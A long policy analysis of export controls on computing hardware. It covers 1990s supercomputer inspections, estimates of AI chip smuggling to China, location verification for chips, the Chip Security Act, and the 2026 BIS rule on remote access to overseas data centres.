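The Wassenaar Arrangement has been poorly suited to keeping machine tools from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because Russia is a member and China is not. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Taiwan have therefore restricted sales to Russia through their own sanctions. Russian arms factories already had many imported machines, which can run for decades with maintenance, and intermediaries have continued to bring in more. Chinese manufacturers have also become major suppliers.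 Their machines may be less precise than the best German or Japanese ones, which matters for some missile and aircraft parts but much less for artillery shells.

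## Following equipment after the sale

Export licences depend on what buyers say they will do. In post-shipment verification, officials visit a buyer to check whether the equipment is at the location on the licence and whether the buyer is using it as promised. In 1997 the US Congress ordered such a check on every powerful computer sold to certain countries. Inspectors fell hundreds of visits behind, and there could be far more AI chips to check, since they now number in the millions.

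### The inspection law of 1998

The defence authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before each sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to a country in the third tier of the 1996 rules. That tier had about 50 countries, including China and Russia. After each notice, five agencies had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The department also had to check each machine after delivery.

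Since 1996 exporters had mostly judged for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. The nonproliferation campaigner Gary Milhollin called this a "dishonor system" because exporters made money by not looking closely (quoted in Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). The Clinton administration at one point threatened to veto the new law, but backed down.

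China had refused American inspections since the early 1980s, on the ground that they infringed its sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to cooperate. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the 1999 report by Christopher Cox's committee, lists its conditions:

- China treated American requests for a check as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American embassy staff could attend only if China invited them.
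- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
- Nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived.

By 12 November 1998, the two governments had completed one check. The agreement didn't apply to computers that had arrived before late June, or to those that American firms had sold without a licence. That excluded nearly all the American computers in China, which may have received 603 above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996, only 23 of them under licence. The Commerce Department planned to bring more sales under the agreement by having exporters ask for a Chinese government certificate, but the office that would issue the certificates reportedly had five employees.

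In January 2002 a Commerce official, Michael Garcia, told Congress that the department was about 700 inspections behind. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the backlog included computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. Garcia also said that China had denied officials access to some advanced computers with possible military uses. The House nevertheless voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 to keep the law.

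### American computers in weapons laboratories

Congress had passed the law largely because of three cases that came to light in 1997. In February, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Each was reportedly rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers. The company said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science. But the Commerce Department's 1995 directory of Russian defence firms and the customer's website both listed the customer as a nuclear weapons design centre, so a quick check before the sale would have been more useful than any later visit.

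The laboratory at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, obtained 16 IBM computers after Washington had refused to license such sales. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed. The United States first demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiation, it accepted a Russian offer to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre. The centre opened in the same town in October 1999.

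The Chinese case ended better for the U.S. government. In December 1996, a Hong Kong reseller of Sun Microsystems computers sold one to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before it was delivered, someone resold it to an institute in Changsha, which received it in March 1997. Frank Deliberti, an American export enforcement official, asked the U.S. embassy in Beijing about the Changsha institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to recover the computer.

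China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military links. It later said the institute didn't exist and the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company reportedly owned by China's defence-industry commission. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The ministry refused to help recover the computer, calling the matter a misunderstanding between private parties. The machine was nevertheless back in the United States by 6 November.

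Sun got its computer back within eight months of delivery, probably because it was one large machine at a known address and neither the company nor Beijing wanted a scandal. A routine inspection didn't find the machine. In January 1998 a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority reported that nobody had inspected any supercomputer in China, before or after sale.

### What a visit can show

Checks had problems in other countries too. GAO examined those the Commerce Department made from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in countries of concern, including China, India, Russia and Israel. The department had approved 7,680 licences for these countries and completed 428 checks, equal to about 6% of the licences. It rated 82% of the checks favourable.

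In 62 cases, inspectors gave a favourable rating without seeing the item. They carried out 104 checks at the importer's office instead of the user's. On one visit in Russia, all but one of an importer's thermal cameras were out with sales staff, so the inspectors accepted the company's word.

Nearly every licence had conditions attached, such as a ban on military use, but only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of them. Over three-quarters of the inspectors who answered a survey had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that most of their checks involved. Commerce officials told GAO that no completed enforcement case had started with one of these checks.

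The department replied that GAO had exaggerated the role of the visits, since officials also relied on tips and intelligence. GAO accepted that the visits might deter some buyers. That is plausible, but the deterrent is weak if buyers know that inspectors check 6% of licences, often by asking questions in an office.

Even a competent inspector could usually confirm only where a computer was. Staff at American weapons laboratories told GAO in 1998 that an owner could easily hide what a computer was doing. A specialist might find out from the machine's internal records, but this was expensive and intrusive, and the Commerce Department had by then stopped reviewing such records.

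### How many AI chips have reached China

Analysts have to estimate smuggling from detected cases. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the number of smuggled AI chips was still fairly low but would grow. Its later study, CNAS (2025), put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

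The newest full estimate of chip smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the processing speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. This measure ignores memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

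The researchers combined two separate estimates. For one, they listed public allegations of chip diversion, discounted the doubtful ones, and scaled up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. The allegations came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases.

The share of smuggling that investigators detect makes an enormous difference. If 150,000 of the chips in the known cases really reached China, the implied totals would be:

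| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 80% | 187,500 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI uses a central figure of about 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught about as often as tax evaders.

For its other estimate, Epoch AI started with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers. Following CNAS's method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold in a year, which it put between 204 and 12,000. It then added a share for chips that buyers had smuggled in without a dealer.

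The estimate based on diversion has a median of about 530,000, and the one based on sellers has a median of about 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom, which made the two ranges almost certain to overlap.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips could explain the gap. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade data and also finds that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

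Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's. That implies China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents out of 22 million worldwide. Controls that miss this many chips are failing badly to stop smuggling, but they could still be keeping China's total well below what its companies would otherwise have bought.

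### Prosecutions and BIS's workload

The largest prosecution so far began on 19 March 2026, when American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. *AI Chip Smuggling*, a report by the British research institute BISI, says prosecutors accuse Liaw and two colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China in 2024 and 2025 and deceiving auditors. According to Epoch AI, the indictment states that $510 million of these servers reached China and suggests that at least half of the total did. Later that month, the authorities arrested three other people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

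The Super Micro case covers about 80,000 chips, far more than prosecutors' cases in 2025. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 H100s in a case involving ALX Solutions and 1,776 in one involving Hao Global, where the chips are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. If the Super Micro allegations are true, a handful of people with access to a large manufacturer moved far more chips than the small dealers did, so breaking up one such group could reduce smuggling considerably.

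BIS has few people for this work, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained". In fiscal 2025, BIS averaged 25 checks on buyers in each country it visited, and those checks covered all kinds of goods. The Super Micro case alone involved enough chips to fill 10,000 servers with eight chips each.

American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can lead investigators to a smuggler's warehouse, but only if they already suspect the shipment. Insiders can also provide leads, as in the Toshiba case. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip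 smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026).

### Limits built into the product

A manufacturer can reduce the need for inspectors by building a restriction into the product. Since COCOM's time, makers of civilian GPS receivers have programmed them to stop working at high altitudes and speeds, traditionally above about 18,000 metres and about 515 metres a second. These limits don't affect airliners, which fly at around 12,000 metres and half that speed, but a long-range ballistic missile soon exceeds both. Current international guidelines on missile technology use a speed of 600 metres a second.

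The GPS limit has been easy to keep because very few civilian customers want the feature it removes. The main exceptions are people who fly high-altitude balloons, since some receivers shut off above the height limit even when moving slowly. But the limit doesn't stop cruise missiles and drones from using ordinary receivers, because they fly low and slowly enough to stay within it. Skilled engineers can also write their own receiver software without the limit.

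Some machine tool makers, especially in Japan, fit their machines with a sensor that detects when somebody moves them. A moved machine stops working until the maker unlocks it, so the maker can ask where it has gone. This works well for a ten-tonne machine that normally stays in one factory for years, but it would work less well for AI servers, which data-centre operators have ordinary reasons to move. The method also depends on the maker refusing to unlock a machine for a paying customer.

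### Checking location by signal delay

An AI chip normally works in a data centre with a network connection, so a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, can check roughly where the chip is. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance, because the number is random, and another device can't answer for it without the key.

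No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip's distance is at most half the reply time multiplied by the speed of light. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic maximum is lower.

| Reply time (milliseconds) | Absolute maximum distance (km) | Maximum through fibre (km) |
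|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 750 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 4 milliseconds. That chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The nearest large Chinese territory, Hainan island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

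A slow reply proves much less. A 40-millisecond delay could mean that the chip is thousands of kilometres away, that the network is busy, or that the signal took an indirect route. So the check can confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but it can't prove that a chip is in China.

Landmark servers also have to be close to the chips, particularly near a border. A server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from China, would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out that the chip was in China, and ordinary delays in the chip and the network could use up much of that time.

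A GPS receiver would be more precise, but an owner can imitate the radio signals it uses to work out its position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, judges the delay method harder to fool and still precise enough for export controls. IAPS thinks developers could implement it entirely in software, and estimates that setting up and running a system for several years would cost under $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that manufacturers could put it on existing chips through an update, and that even an imperfect system could give early warning of smuggling.

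### Congress and Nvidia

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) that August would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before it could be exported, starting within a year of the bill becoming law.

The bill has since been revised to let the Commerce Department choose among several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and location signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave the effort new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip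 Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

These options differ greatly in strength. A company's statement about where its chips are is reliable only if the company is honest. Toshiba Machine got false declarations past Japanese officials because they relied on the company's honesty. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is too long. In November 2026, members of Congress were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

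Nvidia seems to have been more positive about location checks in private than its industry association has been in public. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

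The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location-checking software is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on H100s. In 2025 independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Nvidia also offers customers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, but it is optional, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. A basic check therefore looks feasible, but it is much less certain that it would survive a determined attack.

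### Objections on tampering, security and trust

The delay method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler can copy the key to a small device near the landmark server, that device can answer on time while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy. To replace keys, the method would have to distinguish among millions of chips.

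Even if smugglers can extract the keys, the work involved could still be a serious obstacle. A laboratory that needs a week of skilled work for each chip can't easily process 80,000 of them. But a single software flaw that exposed every key would defeat the whole system at once.

An owner can also disconnect a chip. BIS would notice the missing replies, but it wouldn't know where the chip was or whether it had just broken. BIS would then have to ask the registered owner to produce it. This would work best when the owner wanted to buy more chips, because BIS or the manufacturer could hold up the next order. That threat wouldn't deter a shell company that planned to disappear after one purchase.

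Critics also worry that the bill would make chips less secure. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that it would create a new "attack surface", another part of the system that hackers could try to exploit, and that adding it to the defence act cuts short the debate. Nvidia's slogan against such measures is "no backdoors". A location check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches. But Foster planned a separate measure that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and a flaw in that could let an attacker shut down a data centre. Opponents sometimes treat the two proposals as one, although their risks are quite different.

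Foreign customers may not care about the distinction. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve their trust in American technology. A Brazilian bank whose chips regularly respond to an American server might worry about what Washington will require next. Nvidia's customers currently have few alternatives of similar quality, so most would probably accept the check. But as Chinese chips improve, customers could switch to them, just as satellite buyers switched to satellites without American parts.

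### Which checks work for millions of chips

Even when the United States exported only a few thousand supercomputers a year, the government could not keep up with the few hundred that went to China. If BIS used each of its 1,840 annual checks to inspect one eight-chip server, it would see fewer than 15,000 chips, less than 0.1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world. Many of those chips are in the United States and don't need an export check, but inspectors still can't look at every exported chip.

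Inspectors may not need to check every chip. AI chips are mostly in large data centres, so one visit can cover thousands of them, and inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose a data centre should have 50,000 chips and the owner has secretly moved 10% of them to China. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to pick about 300 for a similar chance. The required sample size barely increases for larger data centres.

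Sampling works only if BIS has a reliable list of serial numbers, the owner can't put false numbers on other equipment, and the inspector arrives before the owner can bring chips back. IAPS recommends a central registry of chips, which would provide the list. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. But a registry and a sample would quickly show whether a gap of that size was real.

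Signal checks can cover far more chips, because software can repeat them every day at almost no extra cost. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who compared five ways to verify a chip's location, including video inspections and sending chips in by post. The researchers judged that only physical inspections and signal checks were secure, accurate, repeatable and possible to verify. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks did.

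That result depends on assumptions about how often smugglers defeat each method, and nobody has tested those assumptions against real smugglers. The researchers say that signal checks have serious limitations and recommend inspections as a follow-up. Signal checks could account for most chips automatically, leaving BIS to send its few inspectors to the data centres where chips had stopped replying.

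Neither method shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Inspectors in the 1990s also had trouble telling who was using a supercomputer, but a buyer then usually needed to have the machine nearby. Now a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that passes every location check.

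## Overseas data centres and rented computing power

Chinese developers barred from buying advanced Nvidia chips could for years rent time on them in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* calls this gap simple. Suppose a company in Beijing wants to use 5,000 H200s for three months. It rents them from a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, sends its training data over the internet and downloads the finished model. The chips never leave Malaysia, where the owner bought them lawfully.

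A Chinese company that trains a model in an overseas data centre only has to bring the model to China. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 40 minutes.

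To influence who uses the chips after delivery, the government has to make the licence depend on the data centre's customers as well as its owner.

### Why renting was lawful

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server if they couldn't download it and didn't receive its code or any controlled technology.

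The deemed-export rule covers showing controlled design files to a Chinese engineer, but renting someone a computer does not count as an export. The engineer learns something that could help China make the product, while the renter learns almost nothing about how to build a computer. This distinction made sense when officials mainly worried that a rival would keep or copy a machine. With AI chips, they worry mostly about the models a rival can train, and a rival can train them as well on rented chips as on its own.

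Renting gives the supplier more control than selling. A provider can cut off a customer at short notice, whereas a chip already in China will keep working for years. This is a reasonable argument for preferring rentals to sales, but the added control only helps if the provider knows who the customer is and is willing to lose the business. The provider also can't recall a model that the customer has already downloaded.

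### The AI Diffusion Rule's country limits

The first broad attempt to close the gap was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It largely exempted close allies such as Britain and Japan, and limited most other countries to importing 790 million TPP of computing power each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. This also capped the number of these chips Chinese companies could rent in each country.

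There were ways to import more. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes an exception for small orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s. Data-centre companies could also apply for approved status, for which BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists security requirements covering ownership, staff and supply chains.

The rule's separate control on model weights also affected some rentals. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider that trained a model for a customer could in some cases be helping that customer break the law. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model.

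Officials can enforce a limit on the total number of chips without identifying every customer, but such a limit also restricts customers who pose no threat. A Brazilian university and a front company for a Chinese laboratory would have drawn on the same national allowance. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

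From November 2023, BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, and it gave a Chinese cloud provider as an example of such a company. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new system of worldwide licensing. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some companies wondered whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

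BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026, about a year later, that the requirement still applied. In the same guidance, it told genuine data-centre operators they could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". So a Chinese company clearly needed a licence to bring its own H200s to Johor, but it could still rent H200s from a Malaysian company without one.

### Which data centres need a licence

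BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published on 19 November 2026, extends licensing to rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

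The rule can apply to a data centre in any country because it uses the list of embargoed countries to identify customers. A data centre in Norway with a large Chinese customer therefore falls under it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That threshold equals about 760 H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or about 2,400 of the older A100s, which is a lot of computing power for a university department but little for a leading AI developer.

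The threshold will also allow more AI training as algorithms improve. The training run in the earlier example, which takes 20,000 A100s today, would need about 790 H200s in two years, just above the threshold, and fewer than 760 a few weeks later. Officials had to keep raising the supercomputer limits, but they would have to lower this threshold to keep covering the same AI training run.

Morrison Foerster says the rule counts the chips in linked data centres together if the sites share work as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing 1,000 H200s between two such sites. But a developer could rent 700 from each of ten unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at every one. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. It could still run finished models or test many small ideas.

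It is less clear whether a provider with, say, fifty small Chinese customers must add together the computing power it provides to all of them. BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and suggests that firms comment on how the rule adds up computing power.

The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Servers with only a small share of American content are not exempt. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

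Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. BIS argues that they do not pose the same security threat. But a company could use the same chips to train a language model when demand for recommendations is low, so someone still has to check how the chips are used.

### The five countries and the American exception

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

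The exception for companies with American headquarters also covers those with an American ultimate parent. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that it depends on monthly reports. It doesn't cover the requirement for data centres with Chinese customers:

| Data centre | No large Chinese customer | Chinese customer above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
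| American-owned, in Malaysia | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | No licence | Licence |

### When each part applies

BIS released the text in mid-November, and it took effect on publication. The main dates are:

- 19 November 2026: both licence requirements begin. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day allowance.
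- 19 January 2027: the period for public comments ends.
- 17 February 2027: data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before publication must have a licence to continue.

The rule's 90-day period applies only to existing data-centre services, so a firm with an unshipped order for a Malaysian-owned data centre needed a licence on 19 November. But Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the whole rule would take effect in 90 days, and Johnson wrote that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

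If BIS takes 62 days per application, its 2025 average, existing providers would have to apply by about 17 December to get an answer by the 17 February deadline. A new kind of application could easily take longer.

BIS says providers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a data centre that plans to buy more chips, but a much less serious one to a data centre that is full and expects to close in a few years. The legal status of past rentals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments with Chinese customers "significant but contestable", and companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to contest them.

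### Identifying the real customer

A Chinese developer can conceal its identity by renting chips through other companies. It might pay a consultancy in Dubai, which rents the chips through a reseller in Singapore. The rule covers this indirect access, and BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. But the data centre's records may show only the reseller. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knew, which prosecutors may find hard to prove.

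A developer could also move its headquarters. If its parent company is really in Singapore, the licence requirement may not apply, even if most of its engineers work in Beijing. Checking ownership and control, as BIS instructs, should expose a parent that exists only on paper, but it helps less when the founders have actually moved the company.

Providers can profit from not asking questions about their customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting out 5,000 chips for three months would bring in about $22 million. Milhollin made the same objection to the 1996 supercomputer rules.

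But large rentals are in some ways easier to police than shipments. Few customers spend $22 million on computing in three months, so a provider can investigate each one. It also knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and it can stop the service if the customer's story proves false. An exporter can do little of this once it has sold a chip. The rule should therefore work better against big training runs than against many small rentals.

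BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented. The same small BIS staff that handles smuggled chips will still have to process the applications and investigate violations.

### Costs to partners and the pull towards other suppliers

The November rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule. It does not cap each country's imports, and it adds a general licence requirement for five countries instead of most of the world. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls the rule an important step.

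The harm to the five countries could still be large. If a Malaysian company and an American company build identical data centres in Johor, neither with Chinese customers, only the Malaysian company must wait for a licence. BIS has some reason to treat them differently, since it can more easily investigate and punish a company with an American parent. But the exception also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. Some COCOM members suspected the US government of using security rules to help its own firms, and Malaysia could reasonably suspect the same.

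Data centres that depend on Chinese customers also have a reason to buy chips that the United States doesn't control, much as satellite buyers did. Under the foreign direct product rule, those are mainly Chinese chips, so the data centres' ability to switch depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough to supply customers abroad as well as at home. If they can, the rule could help Chinese chipmakers find foreign customers.

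The restriction could also move computing to China instead of preventing it. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips in Johor will want more chips at home, whether smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made. The restriction reduces the developer's total computing power only to the extent that the developer can't replace what it was renting.

### The first few weeks

The clearest evidence that overseas computing matters to a Chinese developer concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. According to Faisal's summary, Moonshot rents its computing power for training and prioritises overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access.

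That would mean two major releases in two years instead of four. Moonshot would not necessarily fall twice as far behind, because each release could include more improvements. The estimate is one company's internal expectation, passed on by unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows smaller rentals and lets BIS license larger ones. A developer that mostly uses its own chips in China would lose much less.

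Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source said the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late when Reuters published its report on 26 November, one week after the rule took effect, and existing rentals could continue until February. The rule can hardly explain the missed November release, though it may well lengthen the delay.

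American AI companies were also making it harder for Chinese developers to use distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as facing both pressures at once. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes a possible lag of up to nine months to export controls, the crackdown on distillation and the state of Chinese chips together. Even if that forecast proves right, we can't tell from it how much of the lag came from the rule on rentals.

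By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Companies had had time to change their plans, but the rule could not yet have affected many finished models, which take months to train. Better evidence could come after 17 February, when existing providers will need licences. If Moonshot then slows down much more than Chinese developers that train on their own chips at home, the loss of rented computing power would be a likely cause, since the crackdown on distillation affects both groups.

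## When the target makes its own

Chinese developers who can't buy or rent enough Nvidia chips can use Chinese ones instead. To replace an import, a country first has to buy, steal or invent the technology. Its engineers then have to learn to use it, and its factories have to produce it in quantity with few enough defects to be affordable. Absorption is a country's ability to use, reproduce and improve on technology it has acquired. Chinese companies have been much better at this than Soviet factories were, but in 2026 they still can't make nearly enough advanced AI chips.

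### The Soviet collection effort

The Soviet Union ran two programmes to acquire Western technology, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). In one, the commission that coordinated weapons development collected documents and single samples for designers to study. Ministries sent it requests, and it passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors, with a budget for each. In the late 1970s it set aside about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme fully met more than 3,500 requests and brought in over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents.

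The trade ministry and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which bought factory equipment in bulk, often through front companies and Western middlemen. In about ten years it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. One year's acquisitions in the early 1970s included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating the silicon and 10 machines for lining up circuit patterns on it. Until 1980, Soviet buyers could also import hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon legally, because Western governments didn't yet control it.

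Soviet engineers learned to use much of the imported equipment. They copied Intel's 8080A processor closely enough to give their version nearly the same part number, and they based a family of computers on the IBM 370. The Pentagon said the American lead had fallen from 10–12 years to 4–6, and attributed much of the fall to the imports. It didn't explain how it had measured the lead, and it published the figures while arguing for tighter controls.

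The Soviet Union was less successful at mass production. The Pentagon thought Soviet basic research was sound but that industry had trouble putting advanced devices into mass production. Even after a decade of equipping its own chip factories, the Soviet bloc may have been importing as many as 100 million finished chips a year through trading companies.

### Why copying kept the Soviet Union behind

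The historian Chris Miller, whose work *Hard Then, Harder Now* summarises, blames the Soviet strategy of copying. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. If it takes five years to copy a chip and equip a factory to make it, the design is five years old when production starts. If the engineers then copy the newest Western chip, that design will also be five years old by the time they can produce it. Better equipment can shorten the delay, but a country that only copies can't eliminate it.

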